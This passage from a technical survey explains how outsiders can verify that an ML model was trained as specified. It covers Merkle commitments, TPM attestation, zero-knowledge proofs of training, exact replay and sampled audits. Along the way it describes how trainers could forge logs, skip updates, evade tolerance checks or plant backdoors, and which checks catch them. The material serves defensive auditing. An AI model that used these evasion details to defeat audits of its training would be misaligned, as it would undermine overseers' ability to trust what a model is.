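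Publishing a separate fingerprint for each of SMIRK's roughly 111,000 training images would be clumsy. A *Merkle tree* reduces them to one. Suppose a dataset has four files: A and B hold images, C holds the labels, and D lists which images belong to the training set. H stands for the hash function, and ‖ for joining two pieces of data end to end:

| Level | Fingerprints |
|---|---|
| Leaves | a = H(A), b = H(B), c = H(C), d = H(D) |
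| Pairs | ab = H(a ‖ b), cd = H(c ‖ d) |
| Root | root = H(ab ‖ cd) |

If someone corrects one label in C, c changes, and so do cd and the root. To show an assessor that C belongs to the dataset, the developer hands over C, d and ab. The assessor computes c from C, cd from c and d, and the root from ab and cd, then compares the result with the published root. The assessor never needs A, B or D. Doubling the dataset adds only one fingerprint to this check, so for 111,000 images it takes 17 fingerprints, or 544 bytes. The same kind of tree also works for checkpoints.

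Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, compute each leaf from a training example, its label, and notes on its source, licence and preprocessing, so nobody can move a label to another image without changing the root. A developer could also build a tree from the images alone, with its leaves sorted by fingerprint. They could then show that a test image is absent by producing the two neighbouring leaves its fingerprint would fall between. This check detects only exact copies. Cropping or re-saving an image changes its fingerprint completely, so the check would miss the near-copies that inflated the brain-scan scores.

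A plain fingerprint can also reveal what a file contains. If the file holds only the word "benign" or "malignant", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. Adding a long secret random number to the file before hashing prevents this, and the result is called a *commitment*. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, state that a commitment must reveal nothing about the file and that its author must be unable to pass off a different file as the original later.

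### What a signed log proves

A training program can also log each update as it happens. Akgül and colleagues link the entries into a chain:

new fingerprint = H(previous fingerprint ‖ H(update) ‖ learning rate ‖ details)

The details include the step, the epoch and a commitment to the batch. Altering entry 500 changes every fingerprint after it. For SMIRK's 140,000 updates, the fingerprints would take up 4.5 MB. Hashing all 30 MB of weights after every update would mean processing 4.2 TB, or about 70 minutes of work at 1 GB a second.

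The trainer digitally signs the entries so that outsiders can tell whose they are. But a trainer who holds the whole log can still rewrite it from any entry onwards and sign it again. To prevent this, the trainer has to regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone outside, such as an assessor or a public register. This makes the log *append-only*, meaning that the trainer can add entries but cannot change old ones without causing a mismatch.

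Such a log proves that whoever holds the key wrote these entries by a certain date and has not altered them since. That would help after a crash, when a company might be tempted to change its records. But the log does not prove that the entries were true when the trainer wrote them. A trainer can stop after 14 epochs and sign an entry for 20, or fingerprint the cleaned dataset and train on the old one. In their June 2026 proposal, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out that a trainer could even fabricate a full set of consistent commitments for a computation that never took place.

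One proposal is for an auditor to install a device that records the traffic between the trainer's machines, then compare that traffic with the log. This suits language models that train on thousands of machines. A detector like SMIRK's can be trained on a single server, and the device cannot record traffic inside one.

Detailed logging adds fairly little training time, even for large models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that GPUs fingerprint six intermediate results in every layer at every step. Reading those results from memory slowed training by 0.2%, and a trial program that condensed them added 1.6% to 3.3%. They expect an optimized version to add 0.5% to 1.5%. Making training deterministic, so that someone could later reproduce the logged values, added another 1.6% to 8.2% for a language model with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs.

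### Bills of materials and attestation

Manufacturers list the parts of a product in a *bill of materials*. An AI bill of materials lists the data, code, starting weights and settings used to make a model, and includes a fingerprint of the finished weights. A bill for the stop-sign detector would include the truck's weights. But a list that a company fills in by hand has the same weakness as a signed log.

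Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, describe a demonstration by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organization, and the company Mithril Security, in which a security chip produces the evidence. Most servers have such a chip, called a *trusted platform module* (TPM). It stores signing keys and has registers that software cannot simply overwrite. Software can only extend a register:

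new value = H(old value ‖ fingerprint of the next item)

This is the chain from the signed log again, except that the chip holds it. The demonstration system, AICert, works roughly as follows:

1. As the machine starts, it fingerprints its firmware, the program that loads the operating system, and important system files, and adds them to the registers. A modified file leads to a different final value.
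2. It adds fingerprints of the training code, the settings and the data.
3. The training program runs.
4. The machine adds a fingerprint of the finished weights.
5. The chip signs the register values. This signed statement is the *attestation*.
6. The verifier checks the signature, works out what the registers should contain if the machine ran the approved software, and compares the fingerprints with those of the data and the released model.

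If the training program had opened an old label folder, the data fingerprint would be wrong. If an engineer released a checkpoint from a different run, the weights would not match the attestation.

A TPM records which software started but does little to protect that software while it runs. In a *trusted execution environment*, the processor isolates a program's memory from everything else on the machine, usually by encrypting it, so that even the machine's owner cannot read or change it. Such hardware can both certify that a particular program produced an output and keep the program's data confidential (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*). A hospital could therefore send encrypted scans to a rented machine and release the key only after an attestation shows that the agreed program is running.

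For training, the isolation has to include the GPU. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) reported that protected GPUs could not yet work together on one job, though NVIDIA had suggested that its next generation would. A small detector needs only one GPU. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) rates the slowdown from trusted execution as low. But the machine has to encrypt all data passing between the main processor and the GPU, so a small network that reads many images probably slows down more than a large language model that reads short texts.

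All this depends on the hardware keeping its keys secret and its programs isolated. Someone who obtained a signing key could sign an attestation for a run that never happened, and a verifier could not tell that attestation from a real one. If the isolation failed, an attacker could change the data or the weights after the machine had fingerprinted them. Petrie and colleagues propose sealed enclosures that erase the keys when someone tampers with them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think new chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators.

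AICert used a virtual TPM, which the cloud provider supplies as software, so its verifier also had to trust the provider, Microsoft. A carmaker could reasonably accept that if its supplier rents the machines from Microsoft and has no control over the keys. The demonstration covered only fine-tuning, in which a developer continues training an existing model. It could use only public data, which rules out confidential scans, and no third party had audited it.

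Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but they also list detecting poisoned data and models as unfinished work. The second statement is more accurate, because an attestation identifies the data and the program, but someone still has to examine them. If the approved code resizes images wrongly, or a defective chip multiplies wrongly, the attestation is still valid.

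### Turning a weight update into equations

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a proof of training, the trainer commits to the dataset and the weights, and proves that the specified procedure produces those weights from that dataset. The most important property for a verifier is *soundness*. *ZKBoost* (2026), which applies such proofs to a method based on decision trees, defines soundness to mean that anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset from which the stated procedure gives the stated model.

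The proof systems can only add and multiply whole numbers, keeping the remainder after dividing by a large prime. Developers therefore multiply every weight and gradient by a scale and round the result. With a scale of 1,000, a weight of 0.5 becomes 500, a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 10, and a gradient of 0.27 becomes 270. The product of the learning rate and the gradient, 2,700, has been scaled twice, so the program has to divide it by 1,000 and round to the nearest whole number, which gives 3.

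The proof system can't divide and round directly. Instead, the trainer supplies the answer q and a remainder r and proves that they satisfy an equation from Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*:

2 × 2,700 + 1,000 = 2,000 × q + r, where r is at least 0 and less than 2,000

new weight = 500 − q

Here q = 3 and r = 400, so the new weight is 497, or 0.497. Exact arithmetic would give 0.4973. If a trainer tried to skip the update by claiming that q = 0, the equation would require r = 6,400, which is outside the permitted range, and the proof would fail. The verifier learns that the numbers satisfy the equation and the range limit, without seeing the secret ones.

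A scale of 1,000 is too coarse for real training because any update smaller than 0.0005 disappears, but a larger scale makes the proof slower. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues needed 47.5 seconds to prove one update of MobileNet v2, a small image classifier with about 3.5 million weights, on one photograph with a scale of 4,096. With a scale of 32,768, they needed 328 seconds. Rounding had little effect on the accuracy of a classifier for 23 skin diseases, which got 38.5% of test images right, compared with 39.0% in ordinary arithmetic.

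Neural networks also use operations that are not sums or products. The commonest is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, express it with two extra numbers that the trainer supplies: the size a of the input z, and s, which is 1 if z is positive and 0 if it is negative. The trainer then proves three equations:

- z = a × (2s − 1)
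- output = a × s
- gradient passed back = incoming gradient × s

For z = −3, a is 3 and s is 0, so the output and the gradient passed back are both 0.

The verifier can check all three equations at once. Moving everything in each equation to one side gives three results, e₁, e₂ and e₃, which should all be 0. The verifier picks a random number x and checks whether e₁ + e₂x + e₃x² = 0. If any of the three is not 0, at most two values of x satisfy this equation. The primes in common use have about 77 digits, so x has so many possible values that a false claim has practically no chance of passing. A related method, the *sumcheck protocol*, reduces the millions of multiplications in a layer to a check at a few random points.

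The sum of whole numbers also does not depend on the order of addition, so the rounding differences between GPUs disappear. But the proof then covers a different calculation from the floating-point one that GPUs normally carry out. This is Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' main objection to existing proofs of training. If the SMIRK team trained in FP16, it could not use these methods to prove that run. It would have to train again in the proof system's arithmetic and release the resulting network. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose checking the GPU's actual floating-point operations on randomly chosen steps. They estimate that a deployable first version is about 36 months away and list 13 unsolved problems.

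### From one update to a whole run

Each proof links the fingerprint of the weights before an update to the fingerprint afterwards. SMIRK's run would need 140,000 such proofs, but *recursive* proofs let a verifier check only one. *VeriSBOM* (2026), which applies zero-knowledge proofs to software bills of materials, describes the technique for any function that a program applies repeatedly. Each proof after the first shows that its own step was correct and that the previous proof was valid, so the last proof covers the whole run. The trainer can also combine the proofs in pairs, then combine the results in pairs until one remains, which takes 18 rounds for 140,000 updates.

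*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, a system that builds proofs of training recursively. The final proof is 1.63 MB and takes 130 milliseconds to check, however many training updates it covers. For VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights, producing the proof took 15 minutes per update of 16 images.

Sun and colleagues had reported less than a second per update a year earlier, for an eight-layer network of similar size with batches of 64. They used a GPU and proved many layers and steps together, without Kaizen's recursion. Both systems also simplified the training. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, whose own system implements softmax, report that neither of these two does. Softmax is the standard last step of a classifier and turns scores into probabilities.

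Later work mostly concerns fine-tuning language models with *LoRA*, which freezes the original weights and trains two small tables of numbers beside each layer. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, LoRA may train only 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million weights. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves that the whole update, including the gradients, was computed correctly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that it takes about 250 seconds per update for a model with 13 billion weights.

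Akgül and colleagues report 17 to 31 seconds per update and a final proof of 4 to 6 MB. Their method also proves that every batch came from the committed dataset and met agreed quotas, such as a balance between classes. A medical device maker could use this to show that half the scans in each epoch had no nodules. But the method approximates some operations, so it allows a small error in each weight at each update, and these errors can add up over a run. In principle, a dishonest trainer could shift a weight by the full allowance in the same direction at every update. With an allowance of 0.00001, the weight could move by as much as 0.1 over 10,000 updates.

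An approach from 2025 called *optimum vicinity* avoids proving the updates at all. It applies to models whose loss has a single lowest point, like a bowl. If the loss curves upwards in every direction by at least μ, then

distance from the best weights ≤ length of the gradient ÷ μ

With μ = 0.1 and a gradient of length 0.001, the weights must be within 0.01 of the best ones. The trainer has to prove only one gradient computation over the whole dataset, however many updates training took. The method also keeps a trainer from gaining much by picking a convenient seed, since honest training from any seed leads to nearly the same weights. Deep networks, such as pedestrian detectors, have many low points, so the method does not extend to them. It also accepts the right weights even if the trainer did not follow the specification to reach them.

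The newest system, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), proves how well a finished language model does on a test. It does not check the training process, although "PoT" stands for "proof of training". The trainer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test material, and the trainer proves the score without revealing the weights. The proof takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, a total that Liang and colleagues calculated by adding separate measurements of each type of operation. A similar method for images could help with leaked test data, because a supplier cannot train on new images that the auditor picks after the weights are fixed. It would not show whether the supplier had followed the specification.

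### Proofs and the size of real networks

| System | What the trainer proves | Example | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, 2023 | Training updates | 10 million weights, batch of 64 | Under 1 second per update |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024 | All updates so far | 10 million weights, batch of 16 | 15 minutes per update |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024 | Training updates, including softmax | 3.5 million weights, one image | 328 seconds per image |
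| *VeriLoRA*, 2025 | A LoRA update | 13 billion weights, mostly frozen | About 250 seconds per update |
| Liang and colleagues, 2026 | A test score | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds in total |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how much computation an image network needs, because a convolution reuses the same weights at every position in the image. SMIRK's detector has 7.5 million weights, and at one second per update, its 140,000 updates would take 39 hours to prove. The proof could take much longer than that, because Sun and colleagues used images of 32 by 32 pixels, and detectors often take images of 640 by 640, which have 400 times as many pixels.

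At Kaizen's speed, proving SMIRK's training run would take about four years. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues report 328 seconds per image for 224 by 224 pixel photographs. SMIRK's training passes about 1.1 million images through the network, counting repeats, so at that rate the proof would take 11.5 years on one machine. The trainer already knows the weights at every step, so it can prove different steps on different machines at the same time, and a hundred machines would take six weeks. A manufacturer could do that once for an important release, but hardly for every candidate network.

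Training on medical scans is even harder to prove. Retraining the lung-nodule detector passes 4,000 new scans through the network 20 times. If each scan took as long to prove as one photograph, the proof would take 304 days on one machine. A CT scan can easily have 300 slices, and if each slice took as long as a photograph, the proof would take 250 years. Freezing most of the network greatly reduces the cost. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated that proving the training of one of their fine-tuned models, which lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, would cost only $282.

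### What the proofs assume and leave out

The proofs rest on assumptions that most cryptographers accept but nobody has proved. One is that nobody can find two files with the same fingerprint. Another concerns *discrete logarithms*. In suitable number systems, anyone can compute gˣ from g and x, but nobody knows an efficient way to recover x, the discrete logarithm, from g and gˣ on an ordinary computer. Sun and colleagues and Liang and colleagues use commitments that depend on this difficulty. A trainer who could compute discrete logarithms, as a sufficiently large quantum computer could, would be able to commit to one set of weights and later open the commitment to another.

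Some proof systems also need a *trusted setup*, which creates public numbers from a secret that everyone involved must then destroy. Anyone who kept the secret could forge proofs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' system can use a setup to which more than 75 parties contributed, which is secure if at least one of them was honest. The system can also run without a setup if it uses a different type of commitment.

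A sound proof catches some faults that an attestation cannot. If a defective GPU multiplies two numbers wrongly, the result does not satisfy the equations, so the trainer cannot prove that update. But the proof covers only what happens after the trainer commits to the data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues state that their method does not protect against poisoned data, although it takes the order of the images from a public source of random bits so that the trainer cannot choose it. Balan and colleagues found that current methods do not fully cover the processing of raw data before training, so a script that enlarges images to the wrong size or drops nodules next to the chest wall could corrupt the data before the proof starts.

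Proofs of training are worth their cost mainly when nobody outside the company may see the data or the weights. A notified body can already demand the training data, and the FDA can inspect a maker's records. A carmaker has no such right over its supplier unless their contract grants it. Even then, for a network as small as SMIRK's, having an assessor sign a confidentiality agreement and retrain the network would be far cheaper than producing a proof.

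## Checking a training run by repeating all or part of it

*Replay* means running all or part of a training run again and comparing the result with what the trainer reported. If an assessor retrains a network and gets a file with the same fingerprint as the original, that is very strong evidence that the original came from the specified run, and it requires no cryptographic proof or special hardware. Replay is not the standard check because runs of the same specification on different hardware seldom match exactly, and repeating a whole run takes about as much computation as the original.

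### Finding the first disputed update

Suppose a supplier trains a detector the size of SMIRK's, and an auditor repeats the 140,000 updates and gets different weights. The mismatch alone does not show who made the error. Srivastava and colleagues settle the question with a binary search, adapted from a method for resolving disputes on blockchains:

1. The supplier and the auditor each fingerprint the weights at the same intervals, say every five updates, and put the 28,000 fingerprints into a Merkle tree.
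2. They compare the two roots. If the roots match, so do all the fingerprints, and the audit is over.
3. If the roots differ, they compare the fingerprints one level down, follow the earlier branch that differs, and repeat. Each round halves the stretch of training in dispute.
4. After about 15 rounds they reach two neighbouring checkpoints. They agree on the first and disagree on the second.
5. A judge loads the agreed weights, repeats the five updates in between, and compares the result with both fingerprints.

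The judge repeats five updates instead of 140,000, so a modest computer is enough. A supplier that will not reveal a fingerprint by the deadline fails the audit, and an auditor who raises a false alarm loses the dispute. The client can hire several auditors, and only one of them needs to be honest to expose a bad run. The verdict shows where the run went wrong but not why, because a defective GPU and deliberate tampering can produce the same mismatch.

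These checks require honest parties to get identical weights, because even a one-bit difference changes the fingerprint. They often can if they use the same type of GPU. Srivastava and colleagues got the same weights every time on one type after fixing the software version, the seed and the deterministic settings. An assessor of a small detector can therefore rent the type of GPU that the supplier used and repeat the whole run. This gets harder over time, because cars may stay on the road longer than cloud providers offer a particular GPU.

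### Making different chips agree

If the auditor has a different type of GPU, rounding differences will make the auditor's weights diverge from the original run's. To prevent this, Srivastava and colleagues train in 64-bit arithmetic and round the output of every layer to 32 bits. This usually removes the differences, but not when the two GPUs' results lie on either side of a rounding boundary.

The supplier therefore keeps a *rounding log*, which records a direction only for values close enough to a rounding boundary that two chips might disagree, and "ignore" for the rest. The auditor copies the recorded directions. Copying a direction for every value would cause new errors. For example, when rounding to whole numbers, if the supplier gets 2.9999 and rounds up to 3, an auditor who gets 3.0001 and also rounds up will end at 4.

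Srivastava and colleagues tested this on NVIDIA A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti GPUs. They trained ResNet-50 from scratch on 50,000 small photographs and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model, on Shakespeare. For every pairing of GPUs, the auditor's weights matched the trainer's exactly.

| | ResNet-50 (23 million weights) | GPT-2 (117 million weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Time per step, without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
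| Time per step, trainer | 28 s | 11 s |
| Time per step, auditor | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Compressed log per step | 91–96 MB | 18–20 MB |

The baseline in the first row also seems to use 64-bit arithmetic, so the slowdown compared with ordinary training may be considerably larger. Srivastava and colleagues list the slower arithmetic as a separate limitation. Even so, training and auditing take about six seconds for the VGG-11 update that Kaizen takes many minutes to prove.

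Storage is the greater problem for image networks. Training ResNet-50 for 100 epochs takes about 78,200 updates, so the log for the whole run would fill about 7 TB. This is almost as much space as saving a copy of the model at every step, since ResNet-50's weights take only 92 MB in 32-bit format. For GPT-2, the log is 140 times smaller than the saved copies would be. The log grows with the size of the layers' outputs, which are large when the input is an image.

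Nearly all of the log is unnecessary, since the auditor needed only about 25 corrections per step for ResNet-50, but nobody can yet predict which 25. Rounding more coarsely, to 28 bits instead of 32, removed the need for corrections in the ResNet-50 tests. Rounding to 26 bits slowed training but did not change accuracy. A supplier might therefore be able to round more coarsely and do without the log, but only after testing its own network on the chips involved.

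Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, remove the cause of the differences instead. Their library, RepOps, makes every chip add numbers in the same order. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a long sum. RepOps calculates many entries at once, which keeps the GPU busy, but adds the terms within each entry one after another. Chips that follow the same rounding standard then produce the same bits without any log. The price is speed:

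| Model and task | GPU | Extra time with RepOps |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million weights), training | T4 | 258% |
| DistilBERT, training | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
| Llama (1 billion weights), training | T4 | 374% |
| Llama (1 billion weights), training | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Llama (8 billion weights), LoRA fine-tuning | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

The smallest model slowed down most on the A100. Small matrices have fewer entries to calculate at once, which leaves more of the GPU idle. A perception network with a few million weights would probably slow down for the same reason. RepOps also supported only 32-bit arithmetic on one GPU, and the models it supported do not use convolutions, so someone would have to write convolution operations for a pedestrian detector.

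Verde itself is a dispute procedure for a client who hires two or more providers to train the same model. The providers do not need to save every update. If each saves 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, SMIRK's run divides into stretches of 1,400 updates. The providers repeat the first stretch on which they disagree, saving 100 checkpoints within it, and then repeat a stretch of 14. In general, with N checkpoints per round, each provider repeats

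1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

of the run, or about 1% when N is 100.

Arun and colleagues then continue the search inside the disputed update. The providers fingerprint the inputs and outputs of every operation, and the referee finds the first operation on which they disagree. Sometimes the fingerprints alone settle the dispute, for instance when one provider used weights that are not in the agreed checkpoint. Otherwise the referee repeats that single operation, which takes roughly a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model. The client gets the right model if at least one provider is honest, but if all of them cheat, the referee still chooses one of their models. The client pays for at least two runs, each slowed by RepOps.

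Badash and colleagues leave the original training unchanged. They worked out how NVIDIA's matrix units add and round by testing them with chosen numbers, such as large values that cancel exactly only if the chip adds them together first. They then wrote a program that repeats the same steps on an ordinary processor. It exactly reproduced the products of 4,096 by 4,096 matrices that three generations of GPU computed in three number formats. The program covers only matrix multiplication and has not reproduced a full training run. An ordinary processor is also much slower than a GPU, so the method seems best suited to the last step of a dispute, when the judge has only a few operations to check.

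### Accepting small differences

A verifier can allow small differences in the results instead of requiring an exact replay. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced the basic method, originally so that the owner of a stolen model could prove they had trained it. The trainer saves checkpoints and a record of the data used between them. The verifier repeats some of the steps and checks that the result is close to the next checkpoint. Later work showed that such logs could be forged.

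One weakness lies in how the verifier measures "close". The usual measure is the distance between two sets of weights, which treats every direction alike. Su and colleagues compare gradients instead, in their system OVIG. If two sets of weights differ by a small amount δ, their gradients differ by approximately

gradient difference ≈ curvature of the loss × δ

An error of 0.001 changes the gradient by 0.1 in a direction where the curvature is 100, but by only 0.00001 in a nearly flat direction where the curvature is 0.01. Comparing gradients is therefore more sensitive to the errors that affect the training objective most.

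To set the limit, someone repeats a short honest run on several types of GPU and records the largest gradient difference for each weight. They calculate 23 percentiles of these differences, such as the 50th (the value that half the differences fall below) and the 90th, and multiply each by three. They use percentiles because a single average could hide a large change to a small group of weights. A replayed stretch passes only if it stays within the limit at every percentile, for both absolute and relative differences.

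During training, the provider saves a checkpoint after each stretch of, say, 2,000 updates. After the provider has committed to all the checkpoints, a random draw selects some stretches, and a committee repeats them.

Su and colleagues tested OVIG against five kinds of attack on a language model and ResNet-152, with other models in some tests. Three were the shortcuts described earlier (dropped images, reused gradients and lower precision), and a fourth altered the inputs. In each test they tampered with 200 of 1,000 stretches. OVIG rejected all 200 and none of the other 800.

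The fifth attacker knew the limit and pushed each update towards a chosen wrong answer as far as the limit allowed. This attack had changed ResNet-152's answer on all 100 of the nearly undecided images when there was no limit, but it changed none under OVIG. With a limit on the distance between weights instead, in the style of *Proof-of-Learning*, the attack succeeded on 60% of the images when the verifier checked one update at a time, and on all of them when it checked ten or more together.

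OVIG rarely rejects honest work. Before the limits were tripled, at most 0.433% of honest steps failed in any test. With the tripled limits, the worst result was 1.1%, when Su and colleagues set the limit on one dataset and used it on another. These rates apply to each stretch, so the chance of wrongly failing an honest provider grows with the number of stretches in an audit. If an audit covers 25 stretches and each has an independent 1.1% chance of failing, an honest provider fails about 24% of the time. A verifier should therefore set a new limit for each new dataset.

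The reported overhead is 14.3% of the computing for an unverified run. This is for a projected run of a million updates to a language model with 24.9 million weights, with a committee of five repeating 5% of the run in stretches of 2,000 updates. It excludes the computing needed to set the limit. Repeating only 1% of the run lowers the overhead to 3.1%. Repeating 5% as single updates would raise the total computing to more than 16 times that of unverified training, largely because the committee would have to load and authenticate many more checkpoints.

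OVIG also depends on most of the committee being honest, and committee members see the training data, which would be a problem for hospital scans. The provider pays a deposit, about $493 in the projected run, and loses it if it fails the audit. That may well deter a provider that wants to save on computing, but it would do little to stop someone who wants to sabotage a car.

### Screening the run with statistics

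SciCheck, by Nguyen and colleagues, combines replay with a statistical test that needs no checkpoints. For the test, the trainer reports about 16 statistics for every batch, such as gradient size and the change in loss. The verifier trains a reference model under the same blueprint and checks whether the trainer's statistics resemble those of the reference model. For the replay, the verifier repeats ten randomly chosen segments of 50 updates and applies the error measure described earlier.

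The most useful statistic is the *effective signal*:

effective signal = (average gradient entry)² ÷ (average squared entry)

If an attacker reverses the sign of a random share s of the entries, their squares stay the same but their average shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2s. The effective signal therefore falls to (1 − 2s)² of its value without the attack. Reversing 10% of the signs leaves 64% of the signal, and reversing 30% leaves 16%, a drop that is easy to see.

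Nguyen and colleagues tried three attacks: reversing signs, corrupting labels, and skipping part of the training while submitting made-up records for it. They report F1 scores, which combine precision (here, the share of rejected runs that were bad) with recall (the share of bad runs that the verifier rejected):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Network, with 100,000 to 500,000 weights | Task | F1 | Honest runs rejected |
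|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Particle-physics signals | 0.966 | 0% |
| Convolutional | Cats and dogs | 0.906 | 4.4% |
| Autoencoder | Reconstructing handwritten digits | 0.976 | 0% |

Replay alone matched the combined result for two of the networks and slightly beat it for the convolutional one. The statistical layer alone scored between 0.43 and 0.61 after tuning, compared with 0.40 for a verifier who rejected every run. It could not detect made-up records that the attacker had based on genuine ones.

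Repeating the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds, but the whole check took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as retraining the network, mostly because of the reference run. Nguyen and colleagues argue that retraining alone cannot show whether a network was trained as specified, because two runs that both follow the specification but start from different weights end with different weights. That is true if the specification doesn't fix the seed, but if it fixes both the seed and the hardware, an assessor with this much computing could repeat the run and compare fingerprints.

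### Checking on the trainer's own machine

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, move the replay to the trainer's computer, so the verifier does not have to retrain anything. A program beside the training code records a *sketch* of the weights before and after every update:

sketch = table of weights × fixed random matrix

The random matrix has far fewer columns than the table, so the sketch is small and quick to compute. If a row has 1,000 weights and the sketch reduces it to 100 numbers, someone would have to alter at least 101 of the weights to change the row without changing the sketch. The sketch after one update must match the sketch before the next, which makes it hard to change the weights between updates without recording it.

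After an update is recorded, a random draw determines whether the program repeats it. Liu and Sharma repeated 1% of updates. The trainer cannot know in advance which updates will be repeated. Restarting until the draw is favourable does not help, because an abandoned run counts as a failure.

The tests used language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, trained on two GPUs, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The overhead was lowest when the GPUs spent much of their time exchanging data, so the system may slow training more for a detector trained on a single GPU. It detected added, removed and replaced text almost every time when the amount was what earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning.

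The low overhead depends on a demanding assumption that obfuscation alone will stop the trainer from copying or modifying the checking program, which runs on a machine the trainer controls. A supplier with a strong motive could study the program for as long as it liked. Liu and Sharma note that a cryptographic proof could replace the obfuscation, but they chose obfuscation because it is faster. They also assume that the verifier has inspected the starting weights, which would be a serious gap for the stop-sign detector that began with a truck's weights.

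### Comparing several providers

A client without a powerful computer can check one provider's training by comparing its results with those of other providers. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) proposes splitting a run into short sub-runs. One provider trains the model, and the client has several others repeat randomly chosen sub-runs. Honest providers should return similar models. A provider that is planting a backdoor is also training the model on a second task, so its model should differ noticeably from the others.

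Jia and colleagues tested the method on language models and on image networks, using eight versions of five backdoor attacks on the image networks, some with triggers that people can hardly see. When half the providers were malicious, the method identified 99.6% of them, and it remained accurate with as few as three providers. It doesn't require a specified type of GPU or knowledge of what the trigger looks like.

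The result assumes that some providers are honest, that the malicious ones do not cooperate, and that each plants a different backdoor. Two rented clouds with the same parent company or contractor might not meet those conditions. The comparison is also fairly tolerant, because honest copies vary. In a later test by Su and colleagues, an attacker who stayed close to six honest copies still changed 64% of the targeted answers in a language model. That test covered only the principle of the comparison, not the complete system, but it suggests that the 99.6% may not hold against an attacker who makes smaller changes.

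### How much of the run to repeat

Suppose a trainer fabricated a share s of the segments in a run. One randomly chosen segment is honest with probability 1 − s, and k independent choices are all honest with probability (1 − s)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one fabricated segment is therefore

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

For a 95% chance, the verifier needs about 3/s segments, by the same arithmetic that gives the limits of a clean test:

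| Share of the run fabricated | Segments to repeat for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of segments that must be checked depends on the share of the work skipped, not on the length of the run. If a provider skips a tenth of the work, checking 29 segments will probably reveal it, whether the run has a thousand segments or a million. This makes sampling very effective against a provider that wants to save money, because skipping enough work to save much is easy to catch, and smaller savings are not worth the risk.

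Repeating a small sample of segments is unlikely to catch sabotage, since an attacker may need to change very little. If one of 100,000 segments is altered, a sample of 29 has a 0.03% chance of including it, and a sample of 299 has a 0.3% chance. For a 95% chance, the verifier would have to repeat 95,000 segments, even without drawing any segment twice.

An extra image in SMIRK's training set, which enters only ten updates, falls between these cases. If the run is divided into segments of 50 updates, there are about 2,800 segments, and the image would usually affect ten of them. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of those ten, the verifier would have to repeat about 725 segments, or a quarter of the run, so it is simpler to repeat the whole run.

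The formula also assumes that an altered segment always fails the comparison. If it fails only with probability d, the chance of catching the trainer drops to 1 − (1 − s × d)ᵏ. With s at 10% and d at one half, the verifier needs 59 segments instead of 29. Nguyen and colleagues saw one altered segment pass. The trainer had done the first 35 updates and fabricated the other 15, but the error was 0.58, within that network's tolerance of 0.65. One extra image among the 400 in a segment would change the weights far less than this fabrication did, so only exact replay is likely to reveal it.

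The trainer must also not learn which segments the verifier will check until the whole run is committed. If the verifier announces its choices one epoch at a time, a trainer who has seen the last choice can safely fabricate the remaining segments. Each segment must also start with the weights that ended the one before, and the last must end with the released file. Otherwise a trainer could submit an honest run for inspection and release a different model. The published version of SciCheck does not yet check that the segments connect this way, though comparing the fingerprints would be enough.

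### When the specification is already poisoned

Replay cannot reveal images that someone poisoned before the team fingerprinted the dataset. An auditor who repeats the run will produce the same backdoored network, and every update will match. In the sampling formula, s is zero because no part of the run departed from its specification, so the chance of detection is zero for any k. Replay also cannot reveal a bug in the named library, a backdoor in the starting weights, or random numbers that a dishonest provider chose.

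A matching replay is still useful when a model misbehaves, because it narrows the search for the cause. If a detector ignores stop signs with stickers and an independent auditor reproduces its weights exactly, investigators can largely rule out a defective chip, skipped updates and tampering during the run. They should then examine the images, labels, code and starting weights.

### Where researchers have tested these methods

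| Method | What gets repeated | Tests on vision models | Reported cost | Who has to be honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | The whole run, exactly | ResNet-50 | 1.2–1.4 times the training time, plus an audit at 1.3–1.7 times | One auditor |
| Arun and colleagues | The whole run, exactly | None | At least two runs, each 1.7–4.7 times as slow | One provider |
| Su and colleagues | A random 5%, within a tolerance | ResNet-152 | 14.3% more computing | Most of the committee |
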